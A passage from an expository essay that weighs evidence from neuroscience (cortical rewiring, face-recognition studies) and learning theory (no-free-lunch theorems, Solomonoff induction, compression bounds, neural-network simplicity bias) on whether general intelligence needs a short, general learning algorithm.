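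So some of what looks like rewiring in blind adults may be an infant pattern that vision would normally have changed. This supports Makin and Krakauer's argument, since an input present at birth isn't new. But it also means the "visual" areas begin life with links to networks for reasoning and language, and that seeing may help make them visual. The study can't fully separate the effects of seeing from ordinary maturation. Some of the infants were premature and had already had up to 20 weeks of visual experience, which made no measurable difference.

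Two other papers from January 2026 suggest that the answer may be mixed. Readers must treat mirror images such as b and d as different letters, even though a cup is the same object facing either way. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* reports that blind Braille readers make this distinction with parietal and object-processing regions rather than the region sighted readers use. These regions were probably already suited to the task because they process geometry. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* describes two ways touch and sound could reach the visual cortex, either through stronger existing links or through connections from the thalamus that an infant's brain would normally prune. Only the second comes close to meeting Makin and Krakauer's requirement for new input.

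The evidence suggests that the cortex is flexible within limits. A patch of cortex can change which sense it serves, and perhaps do quite different work, but its connections and existing strengths limit what it can take on. Recovery from strokes around the time of birth follows the same pattern. When a child loses the language areas on the left and still learns to speak normally, language moves to the matching areas on the right, which already play a smaller part in it, rather than to any spare cortex.

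### A general learner with inborn goals

Byrnes's view that the neocortex learns while other circuits calculate its rewards is compatible with much of the evidence for special-purpose parts. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he describes a neocortex that builds a model of the world and plans actions it predicts will be rewarding. He later calls the two parts the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem, and places the second mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are no use to the animal until it has learned something. This claim is weaker than Mountcastle's, because a system can learn from scratch and still have an elaborate inborn layout.

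According to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp similarly thought that the neocortex is a blank slate at birth and that experience programs it, probably through its interactions with the older brain regions beneath it.

This division answers the stronger part of Cosmides and Tooby's argument. Inborn steering circuits can supply the aversion to siblings, the fear of large spiders and the taste for sugar, none of which an individual could safely learn by trial and error. The general learner only has to find ways to get what the steering circuits reward. Face recognition could work the same way. Newborns turn towards simple face-like patterns within hours of birth, and the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a crude circuit below the cortex makes them do so. The infant would then see many faces, and its cortex would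 become expert at recognising them, even though the genome specified little more than a few dark blobs in the right arrangement.

The steering circuits still count towards the length of the human starting learner, and there may be hundreds of them. But Byrnes notes that an engineer wouldn't need to copy them. If he is right, the human starting learner as a whole could be long and messy while the part that makes us general is short.

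### A large set of tools

Hanson suggests a different way to combine generality with special parts. His model is the metabolism of single-celled organisms, which can live in many environments because they keep far more enzymes than they need in any one place. The surplus takes a lot of resources to maintain, but it means random changes can easily produce new combinations. Animal skeletons don't carry spare bones, which makes them efficient but slow to adapt.

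Hanson argues that the human brain may be built like the metabolism, with a very large set of mental tools and some simple, general ways of searching for useful combinations of them. Evolution, individual learning and culture would all take part in the search. He thinks this explains why young brains start with too many connections and prune them, why practised skills use less of the brain, and why some people function well after losing half their brain. It would also explain the sudden rise of human culture, if our ancestors had collected enough good tools to copy each other reliably.

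In this proposal the search procedure is simple, but the tools are inborn and each may be complex. The starting learner would therefore take a long description, whereas in Cannell's theory most of the tools would be learned. DragonGod's procedure for generating narrow methods is compatible with either view. Hanson's evidence doesn't settle which is right, because a network of identical, trainable parts could also prune its connections, become more efficient with practice and survive damage.

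### Experiments that could tell them apart

Finding more specialised regions in adult brains won't do much to answer the question, because a general learner can develop specialised parts as it learns, as artificial networks do. The useful experiments change what a young brain experiences, or remove a region before it has learned anything.

If the cortex is a general learner, a child who loses the usual face regions at birth should learn to recognise faces using other regions. In 2000, Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy who had suffered brain damage from meningitis when he was a day old. At 16 he still couldn't recognise faces, although he was much better with objects. This suggests that the separation between face and object recognition begins before experience. But this is one patient with damage on both sides of the brain, and he may have lost all the cortex that had suitable connections.

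Raising animals that never see faces tests the opposite prediction. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised this way did not develop the patches of cortex that specialise in faces, though they did develop patches for hands. But Yoichi Sugita had found in 2008 that monkeys raised in a similar way preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects the first time they saw both, and could tell individual faces apart. Byrnes's division predicts roughly this combination of an inborn preference for faces and patches that need experience to develop. The monkeys' ability to tell individual faces apart without practice is harder to explain this way, unless a general skill with visual detail is enough.

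One remaining test is to train rewired ferrets to distinguish angles, which would show whether they can use the map in their auditory cortex. Routing vision to the prefrontal cortex of a newborn animal would be more informative. If an orderly map of angles appeared there, it would be strong evidence that the whole cortex uses one algorithm. If none did, Mountcastle's principle might hold only for the sensory areas. In blind people, if disrupting the primary visual cortex without affecting connected areas made them worse at grammar, that would be decisive evidence that it contributes to grammar.

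Even if neuroscientists showed that the brain uses one common learning algorithm, they still wouldn't know how long that algorithm is. Mountcastle proposed that the same circuit repeats across the cortex, but that circuit could still be complicated. To find out how complicated, neuroscientists would need to work out which of its many cell types, connections and chemical signals the learning depends on.

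## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove about general methods?

The no-free-lunch theorems prove that all methods perform equally well when averaged over a suitably symmetric set of problems. Some writers think this result can settle whether general intelligence must have a simple algorithm, without any evidence from the brain. If the theorems apply to intelligence, a general method looks impossible, and the only way to be good at many things is to have many methods. Hardly anyone disputes the theorems, but people disagree about whether the problems that minds actually face form a set with that symmetry.

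### Learning when anything could come next

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the version for learning. A learner sees a training set, which is a list of inputs with their correct outputs, and has to predict the outputs for other inputs. According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, the result assumes that the data contain no noise, that the score is the fraction of wrong predictions, and that only inputs outside the training set count. If every possible rule linking inputs to outputs is equally likely, any two learners A and B then have the same expected error after seeing the same training set d:

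E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B).

To see why, imagine a lamp controlled by ten switches, which have 1,024 possible settings. A learner has seen 1,000 of them, and the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was up. The lamp could behave in 2^24, or about 17 million, ways on the remaining 24 settings, and all of them fit the observations. For any unseen setting, the lamp is on in exactly half of these possibilities. So a learner that sticks to the first-switch rule averages 12 errors out of 24 across these possibilities, and so does a learner that predicts the opposite.

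Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, traces the idea to David Hume, who argued that past experience gives no logical guarantee about cases we haven't observed.

Machine learning textbooks contain proofs that seem to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because they guarantee good predictions whatever the true rule is. Wolpert replies that these proofs hold the rule fixed and average over the training sets it might produce. They show that a simple rule is very unlikely to fit a large training set by luck. But if all rules are equally likely, the true rule almost certainly has no pattern, so a simple rule that fits a thousand observations has almost certainly fitted them by luck, however unlikely that was. People who find this conclusion absurd don't believe that all rules are equally likely.

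### Searching with no clues

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. A search method tries points one at a time, sees the score of each, and uses the scores so far to choose the next point. Let X be the set of points, Y the set of possible scores, and f a function that gives each point its score. For any two methods a₁ and a₂ and any number of steps m,

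Σ_f P(d_m | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d_m | f, m, a₂),

where d_m is the list of scores seen in the first m steps and the sum runs over every function from X to Y. If a method involves no randomness, each probability is 0 or 1, so the sum just counts the functions that lead to a particular list. Every method gets each list from the same number of functions. Any measure of success that depends only on the list therefore has the same average for every method.

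McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, relays computer scientist Joseph Culberson's intuitive way to see this. Picking a function at random from all the possible ones is the same as rolling dice for each point's score when the search first reaches that point. The scores so far then carry no information about the next one. Any list of m scores has probability 1/|Y|^m, where |Y| is the number of possible scores, regardless of which points the search chooses.

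The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a climber looking for the highest peak does no better, averaged over all possible landscapes, by walking uphill than downhill. Dawkins's weasel program would also lose its advantage if someone randomly shuffled its scores among all 10^40 strings, because keeping partial successes would then be no better than trying new strings at random.

### Three points and seven functions

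A small example has three points, a, b and c, each with a value of 0 or 1. The goal is to find a point with value 1 in as few evaluations as possible, where each evaluation reveals the value of one point. There are eight possible functions, each assigning a value to every point, and seven of them contain a 1. The search stops at the first 1, so every earlier evaluation returns 0 and gives the method nothing to adapt to. Every method therefore amounts to checking the points in a fixed order.

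| Values at a, b, c | Non-decreasing? | Evaluations in the order a, b, c | Evaluations in the order c, b, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | No | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | No | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | No | 1 | 2 |
| **Average over all seven** | | **11/7** | **11/7** |

The other four orders also average 11/7, or about 1.57. A formula in Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the same answer. If n of N points are good, a search needs (N+1)/(n+1) evaluations to find one, averaged over all the ways of placing them. That is 2 for each of the three functions with a single 1, 4/3 for each of the three with two 1s, and 1 for the last, for a total of 11 over the seven functions.

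If only the three non-decreasing functions ever occur, starting at c finds a 1 on the first evaluation, while the order a, b, c takes 2 evaluations on average. The other four functions offset this advantage, because on them starting at c takes 2 evaluations on average and the order a, b, c takes 1.25.

The two programs are equally short, since each just lists three letters. One does better because it matches the problems. With more points, some orders take much longer to describe than others. A thousand points have about 2^8500 possible orders, so most of them need a description of around 8,500 bits, while "left to right" needs hardly any. Averaged over all functions, an order with no pattern does exactly as well as left to right, so having a short description neither helps nor hurts.

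### The exact condition

All methods can tie even when the problems don't include every possible function. In 2001 Christopher Schumacher and colleagues proved that all methods tie on every measure of success if and only if the functions are equally likely and form a set that is *closed under permutation*. This means that if a function is in the set, so is every function made by rearranging its scores among the points. The seven functions in the table form such a set, but the three non-decreasing ones don't, because moving the 1 in 0, 0, 1 to the middle gives 0, 1, 0, which isn't among them.

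In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) extended the condition to functions that aren't equally likely. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) calls this condition *block uniformity*. A block contains all the functions that use the same scores the same number of times. All methods tie if and only if the functions within each block are equally likely. The blocks can have any probabilities. For example, if each function with a single 1 has a probability of 0.2 and each of the other four has a probability of 0.1, every order needs 1.7 evaluations on average.

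Few of the possible sets of functions meet this condition. In the three-point example, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed under permutation. With ten points and two values, the proportion drops to about one in 10^305. These proportions are weak evidence about real problems, which aren't a random selection of functions. As Darrell Whitley and Jean-Paul Watson pointed out, *any* particular set has a tiny chance of being picked at random.

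Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, which uses the fact that points usually have neighbours. If a set closed under permutation contains a map of the altitude of every point in the Alps, it must also contain every map that rearranges those altitudes, including maps that put a valley floor a metre from a summit. Excluding only the landscapes with the steepest possible jumps between neighbours is enough to make a set no longer closed under permutation, and so is excluding only those with the largest possible number of separate low points.

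The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is a more practical example. Ten cities allow 181,440 different trips, but the 45 distances between pairs of cities determine the length of every trip. Randomly shuffling those lengths among the trips would almost never give a result that any set of distances could produce. The full set of travelling salesman problems is therefore far from closed under such shuffling, and the theorems don't rule out one method doing well on all of them.

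Two *particular* methods can tie over a much smaller set. For example, the orders a, b, c and c, b, a tie over just two functions, 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0, because each order takes three evaluations to find the 1 in one function and a single evaluation in the other. Whitley and Jonathan Rowe proved a general result of this kind. McDermott argues that their result has no additional practical force, because nobody has shown that anyone cares about the problems in these smaller sets.

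### Why an ensemble doesn't escape

A procedure for choosing among learning algorithms is itself a learning algorithm, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer an ensemble, though people who favour one sometimes argue that they do, because no single method wins everywhere. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tests several favourite algorithms on part of the data and uses the one that did best, a method called *cross-validation*. A second scientist has the same algorithms but always uses the one that did worst. Both turn a training set into predictions by a fixed rule, so Wolpert concludes that they do equally well on average over all possible functions.

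Even if Professor Smith's search methods have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far, we can't infer that they will keep winning without some assumption about the problems to come. A mind made of specialists has the same difficulty, because it needs some reason to think that the specialist that handled the last problem will suit the next one.

Riccardo Poli and Mario Graff argue for a partial exception. In some systems, a higher-level search looks for a good search method for a small batch of problems. They say that the possible scores of the candidate methods can't form a set closed under permutation, so some ways of choosing a method can be better than others. That seems reasonable, but if the original problems form a closed set, all the candidate methods have the same average score over them, so the system as a whole gains nothing by choosing among them.

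The theorems apply equally to an ensemble with a selector and a compact method. Either can do well if it matches the problems it meets, but not if the problems are symmetric. To use the theorems as evidence for one over the other, someone would have to make an assumption about which problems occur and show that one kind of method matches them better.

The theorems also leave out computing time. Wolpert and Macready count only the number of different points a method evaluates. By their measure, a method that computes for a billion years before each step ties with one that takes a microsecond. This is a serious gap because the compact hypothesis is about efficient methods, and one method could need far less computing time than another even where the theorems make them equal.

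Two methods that tie on average can also perform very differently on individual problems. One method might beat another by a hundred evaluations on a single problem and lose by one evaluation on each of a hundred others. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head distinction, and Wolpert speculates that such a distinction might eventually justify cross-validation.

### Is it enough that the world has structure?

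The usual reply to the theorems is that the real world isn't random. That is true, but Wolpert says it isn't enough. A method's expected performance is

Σ_f P(f) × (its performance on f),

where P(f) is the probability of meeting the function f. The sum is high only if the method does well on the functions that are likely. Wolpert describes this as a method being "aligned" with its problems. In the three-point example, a world of non-increasing functions has just as much structure as a world of non-decreasing ones. But the order that starts at c, which was perfect before, now needs 2 evaluations on average, and the order that starts at a needs 1. Wolpert also proves a no-free-lunch theorem for *distributions* of problems. If one method beats another over some set of distributions, it must lose by a corresponding amount over the rest.

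A method therefore has to match the particular structure of the world, even if its designer can't write that structure down. McDermott suggests that general-purpose methods such as hill-climbing are already specialised to the problems people care about, because researchers have spent decades keeping the methods that worked and abandoning the rest. Natural selection could have matched brains to their surroundings in a similar way.

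McDermott also objects to the common conclusion that we need a different method for every domain. The theorems deal with arbitrary sets of functions, whereas "domain" usually means a field such as vehicle routing or bioinformatics. The problems of interest in all such fields could belong to the small part of the space of functions where one general method does well. That method would do badly on scrambled landscapes that nobody needs to search. McDermott claims only that no theorem rules out such a method, not that one exists. He also criticises researchers who present the finding that different methods win on different test problems as confirmation of the theorems. A few dozen test problems are far too few for the theorems to apply, so the result must have another explanation.

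Whether one method could match the world's structure depends on what that structure is, and the most popular proposal is that real problems have short descriptions. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, showed that no-free-lunch results fail when the functions' description lengths are sufficiently bounded. Everitt and colleagues proved that some search methods do better than others under the universal distribution, though not by much. Wolpert doesn't regard such results as refutations, because they assume a particular distribution of problems.

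### The human brain and the octopus

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorems in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a problem-solving method makes sense only in relation to particular problems. Human intelligence, he wrote, is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He doubted that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea.

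Yudkowsky answered later that year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He argued that our universe is highly ordered and nothing like a random draw from all possible universes, so the theorems don't rule out one mind being much better than another at a huge range of real problems, as humans are better than chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky is right that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out superiority across all conceivable universes, which a human doesn't need in order to be more general than a chimpanzee in this one. Chollet's octopus example raises a separate question about how much of a brain's inductive bias is specific to its own body. The rewired ferrets suggest that a young brain can adapt to some unfamiliar inputs, but nobody has tested whether one could learn to control eight arms.

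But Yudkowsky's answer shows only that general intelligence is possible, not that it is compact. The world could be very orderly in thousands of unrelated ways, with different regularities in faces, grammar and the weather. An ensemble of specialized methods would then suit it best, whereas a single method would be better if the same few regularities turned up everywhere.

Chollet's later position is closer to Yudkowsky's than the essay suggests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across some range of tasks, given what it already knows. He also accepted that human intelligence is general in a limited sense.

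### LeCun, Hassabis and the chessboard

LeCun and Hassabis raised many of the same points when they argued in December 2025. Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence answers the objection from the theorems, which apply only to universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning.

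His claim that brains can in principle learn anything computable is less convincing. He based it on the idea that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. But a computer that can run any program doesn't necessarily have a good way to find the right one from data, and the learning theorem is about how well a learner does on cases it hasn't seen yet. A machine that wrote programs at random would also reach every program eventually, so intelligence depends on which programs a learner tries first.

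LeCun's best example was chess, which he said humans are terrible at because we don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play at once. Hassabis replied that the remarkable thing is that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, along with science and the 747.

Humans can't search millions of chess positions, but they worked out how to build machines that can. LeCun is right that our brains are poorly suited to the task, but Hassabis is also right that they can cope with such tasks. DragonGod's commenter thought a general learner would build a specialist for such a task, though in chess the specialist is a program outside the brain.

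In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) proposes a more formal definition of artificial general intelligence, relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring performance and a resource budget. He argues that without these, the claim that a system is general is undefined rather than false. Specifying them is a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings. Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer count as general. Such a system may perform hardly any worse, however, because if scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the average score by at most 0.01.

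### What survives of the argument for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue that truly universal AI is impossible and that the field should aim for systems that adapt quickly to useful tasks. They also make the point in terms of energy. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those.

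The energy argument is different from the theorem, although they present it as a restatement. The theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited. The energy argument also assumes that learning one task helps little with the next, which is close to assuming the ensemble hypothesis.

Suppose, for example, that each of 100 tasks takes 100 units of effort to learn, and 90 of those units go on material common to all the tasks. Learning the tasks separately takes 10,000 units, but a system that learns the common material once needs only 90 + (100 × 10) = 1,090. If only 10 units are common to all the tasks, that system needs 10 + (100 × 90) = 9,010, which is only about 10% less than learning them separately.

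Even in the favourable case, the general system needs almost eleven times as much effort as a specialist that learns a single task for 100 units. With infinitely many tasks, even ten extra units each would add up without limit. So Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a universal system is out of reach, and that someone who needs only one skill can usually get it with less effort from a specialist. Their example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that made a dramatic advance in predicting the shapes of proteins through training and design choices aimed at that one task. They think an AI that also had to fold laundry wouldn't match it. The exception would be a task with too little data of its own, where practice on related tasks can supply what is missing.

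Their other argument is that tasks can interfere with each other. They accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they cite a 2017 review by Sebastian Ruder to argue that it can also do harm when the tasks compete for the same parts of a network. Suppose a network has a single adjustable weight, w, and the error is (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on the other. Training on either task alone could reduce its error to zero, with w at 1 or −1. The best compromise is w = 0, which leaves an error of 1 on each task. At that point, the adjustments that would reduce the two errors are equal and opposite, so they cancel and training stops.

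A second weight would solve the problem, since each task could have its own. Interference is therefore a reason for a mind with many skills to be large and divided into parts. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some AI models already work this way, sending each query to a different subset of their parameters. But one training procedure can adjust both the parts and the mechanism that chooses between them, so an engineer doesn't have to write the parts by hand. The division is learned and adds little to the starting learner.

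Goldfeder and colleagues also cite results on the difficulty of planning. Finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal can take an infeasible amount of computation in the worst case, and a planner that handles fewer kinds of environment can exploit their structure to avoid this. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, these results concern computing time, so they give good reason to doubt that any planner could be both universal and fast. They are much weaker evidence against a fast planner for ordinary life, because the worst cases may be as rare in practice as scrambled maps of the Alps.

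In the same paper, Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, though the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. On this view, the specialisation comes mostly from what a system trains on, and the training program could still be short. They also doubt that any single architecture could adapt as humans do, but they base this on the claim that the brain is a system of many systems, which depends on the disputed evidence about the cortex.

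## If the world is compressible, can one simple method handle most of it?

If real problems have short descriptions, one general method might work on most of them. Data about faces, grammar and the weather would all be much more compressible than random data of the same size, so a learner that prefers short descriptions could do well on all of them.

### Why nobody can learn random data

Almost no random strings have descriptions much shorter than themselves. At most about one in 520,000 (2^−19) can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

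This matters because anything that predicts data can also compress them. Suppose two people have the same million photographs, and one wants to send the other a yes-or-no label for each. A plain list takes a million bits. If the sender has a program that gets 90% of the labels right, they can send the program and a coded list of its mistakes instead. The list takes about 470,000 bits, so if the program is shorter than 530,000 bits, the labels were compressible. Random labels are almost never compressible, so no short program can predict them well.

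Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If chance alone picks each of n labels from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

where K(p) is the classifier's description length and CE(p) is its cross-entropy, an error score that equals ln C for pure guessing. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can save only about 0.01 bits per label, which corresponds to getting about 56% of them right. Even that is its score on labels its designer has already seen. A longer program could store more of the labels, but that wouldn't help with the next one.

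Goldblum and colleagues used a standard compression program to reduce a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes when they first shuffled the data at random. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes. These data are clearly not random, but 393 megabytes is still more than half the size of the human genome. Compressible data can be far from simple, since a file that size has room for thousands of unrelated regularities.

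### Betting on short programs

The purest form of the preference for short descriptions is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain how it works. It treats everything observed so far as a string x and considers every program whose output starts with x. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The total weight of x is

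M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p),

where the sum covers all those programs, leaving out any with useless bits at the end. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the total weights of the possible continuations.

For example, if the shortest program for the cubic rule that continues 2, 4, 6 with 10 is 30 bits longer than the one for 2n, the cubic rule gets about a billionth as much weight. The shortest program for an object contributes most of the sum, so the object's weight in this distribution, called the *universal distribution*, is about 2^−K, where K is its description length.

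Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weights' bias toward simplicity from an assumption of equal probabilities. Suppose all 100-bit programs are equally likely. A program that needs only 60 bits can end with any 40 bits of padding, so it appears 2^40 times among them. One that needs 70 bits appears 2^30 times, so it is about a thousandth as likely. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that a universal computer fed with coin tosses will print x.

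If a program of K bits generates the observations, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to wrong symbols add up to at most K ln 2, even over an infinite sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693. Each prediction that gives the right symbol less than an even chance adds more than 0.5 to this total, so there can be at most 1,386 such predictions. The limit depends only on the program's length, whether the program describes planets or grammar.

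But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, because that would require knowing what every program eventually prints, including programs that never finish. Like AIXI, it is also short but not compact in DragonGod's sense.

### A free lunch for learning

In Solomonoff induction, the learner is told the right answer after every guess. Wolpert's learning theorem instead assumes that the learner sees one training set and then gets no more feedback. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) ask what happens in Wolpert's setting if the universal distribution replaces the assumption that all rules are equally likely.

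Their first result is that some learner now beats random guessing on yes-or-no problems, provided the set of possible inputs is large and only a fixed number of them lie outside the training set. The proof uses a single pattern, "the answer is always yes". A program for this pattern doesn't get longer as the number of inputs grows, so the pattern keeps a fixed share of the probability. A learner that predicts "yes" whenever all its training examples are labelled "yes" gains from this and can avoid losing anything elsewhere. Lattimore and Hutter fairly call the result "extremely weak", because the gain may be tiny.

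Their second result is much stronger. It concerns a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its training data. If there are n inputs in total, a small fraction θ of them are in the training set, and the true rule has a description length of K bits, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most about

2K / (θn).

With a million inputs, 100,000 labels and a 1,000-bit rule, that is about 2%.

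The training examples have to be well spread. Lattimore and Hutter imagine the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight, all labelled 0, concludes that every label is 0 and gets the other eight wrong. Choosing the training examples by tossing a coin would almost certainly prevent this.

These results partly answer the worry that the world might be orderly in thousands of unrelated ways. A learner that always looks for the simplest rule can learn one rule for faces and an unrelated one for grammar, as long as each rule is short compared with the data available. However, the simplest rule consistent with the data can't be computed in general. Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating it with ordinary compression programs, but nobody knows how much of the guarantee would still hold.

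### How much data a rule needs

Goldblum and colleagues use a related guarantee that applies to networks people can actually train. Let R̂(h) be the error rate of a hypothesis h on n training examples and R(h) its expected error rate on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where K(h) is a version of description length in which each program marks its own end. For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 1,000-bit hypothesis gives

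√( (693 + 3) / 120,000 ) ≈ 0.08.

So if the hypothesis gets 5% of its training examples wrong, its expected error rate is at most about 13%. The gap grows with the square root of the length.

| Length of the hypothesis | Largest gap, 60,000 examples | Largest gap, 6 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2.4 (no guarantee) | 0.24 |

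The formula doesn't include the number of hypotheses a learner could have chosen, so a network with millions of weights can have a good guarantee if its trained form compresses well. The formula holds in any world, including a random one, but there no short hypothesis would fit the training data, so the first term would be high and the guarantee useless.

The same mathematics applies to an ensemble. Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who tests 100 million trained models on 20,000 fresh examples and picks the best. Because naming one of the 100 million models takes only 27 bits, they calculate with 99% confidence that the winner's test score is within 3.4 percentage points of its true performance. So if good specialists exist, choosing one from a very large set of models takes little data.

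One of their demonstrations of a single all-purpose learner is an ensemble of two networks. It blends GoogLeNet, a small image network, with ViT, a larger one, and adds a penalty for relying on ViT. On the small CIFAR-10 data set, GoogLeNet alone scored 94% and ViT 72%. On the much larger ImageNet, GoogLeNet scored 70% and ViT 81%. The blend matched the better network on both, but on a third data set it scored 72%, below GoogLeNet's 75%.

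### Image networks and flight delays

If data from different fields all tend to have short descriptions, a learner designed for one field should also work in others. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which are designed for images where neighbouring pixels are related and an object looks the same wherever it appears. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each column into a pixel, and trained the networks on the resulting images, in which neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

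The networks still predicted well, and a bound based only on their compressed size and training error came close to their test error. This is good evidence that a bias can be useful far outside the field it was designed for, but not that it is the best bias for tables. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022 that decision-tree methods still beat neural networks on typical medium-sized tables, so specialised assumptions remain useful there.

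Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a language model, on number sequences generated by short formulas. The formulas used addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, much as it does under the universal distribution. The bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3.

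GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers repeated the test with untrained, randomly weighted versions of the older GPT-2. In 10-bit strings, these models produced repetitive patterns far more often than chance would. For 100-bit strings, the researchers compared 100,000 samples from each source, measuring a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

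| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, all three sizes | About 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, base | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

The researchers conclude that even untrained language models are biased toward simplicity. With so many samples, that is statistically certain, but the difference from coin tosses is less than 0.4%. Training lowered the average by another 37 to 52. In these longer strings, nearly all of the bias was learned from the text rather than built into the untrained model.

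### Turning the bias down

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) provides better evidence for a bias in the starting learner. The researchers studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given training set perfectly, and most of them are useless on the test.

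The researchers weakened the simplicity bias of some networks by increasing the spread of their random starting weights. They measured the complexity of each function by how much a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 answers. Networks with a weak bias made many more errors on simple functions than networks with a strong one, and both kinds did badly on very complex functions. A learner that chose at random from all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance on any function.

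The difference arises because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner without a strong bias will nearly always learn a complex one. In the strongly biased networks, the starting probability of each function fell at about the same rate as K increased, which cancelled the growth. The weakly biased networks still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more likely than average, but that wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

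Only the starting weights changed in this experiment, so the simplicity bias very likely caused the difference. But the functions were tiny, and the researchers say they are explaining why large networks generalise at all, not what makes one good network better than another.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends building a learner that can represent almost anything and giving it a mild preference for simple solutions. Its basic example is a fifteenth-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers of x. On three problems of different complexity, this polynomial did at least as well at every sample size as both a quadratic and a fifteenth-degree polynomial without the penalty. An engineer who would normally choose a different curve for each problem could use this one for all of them.

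The same approach can replace more specific knowledge. Wilson cites a method that biases a network toward treating rotated molecules alike, without forcing it to. The method often worked as well as building the symmetry in, and much better on data where the symmetry held only approximately.

Critics reply that the simplest rule that fits the data is not always the right one. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half alone was enough to give the correct label. Their networks relied entirely on the digit, and accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the digits. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the usual bias toward simple functions suits image recognition well, but that networks biased toward more complex functions do better on some other tasks, including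 some that use tables of data.

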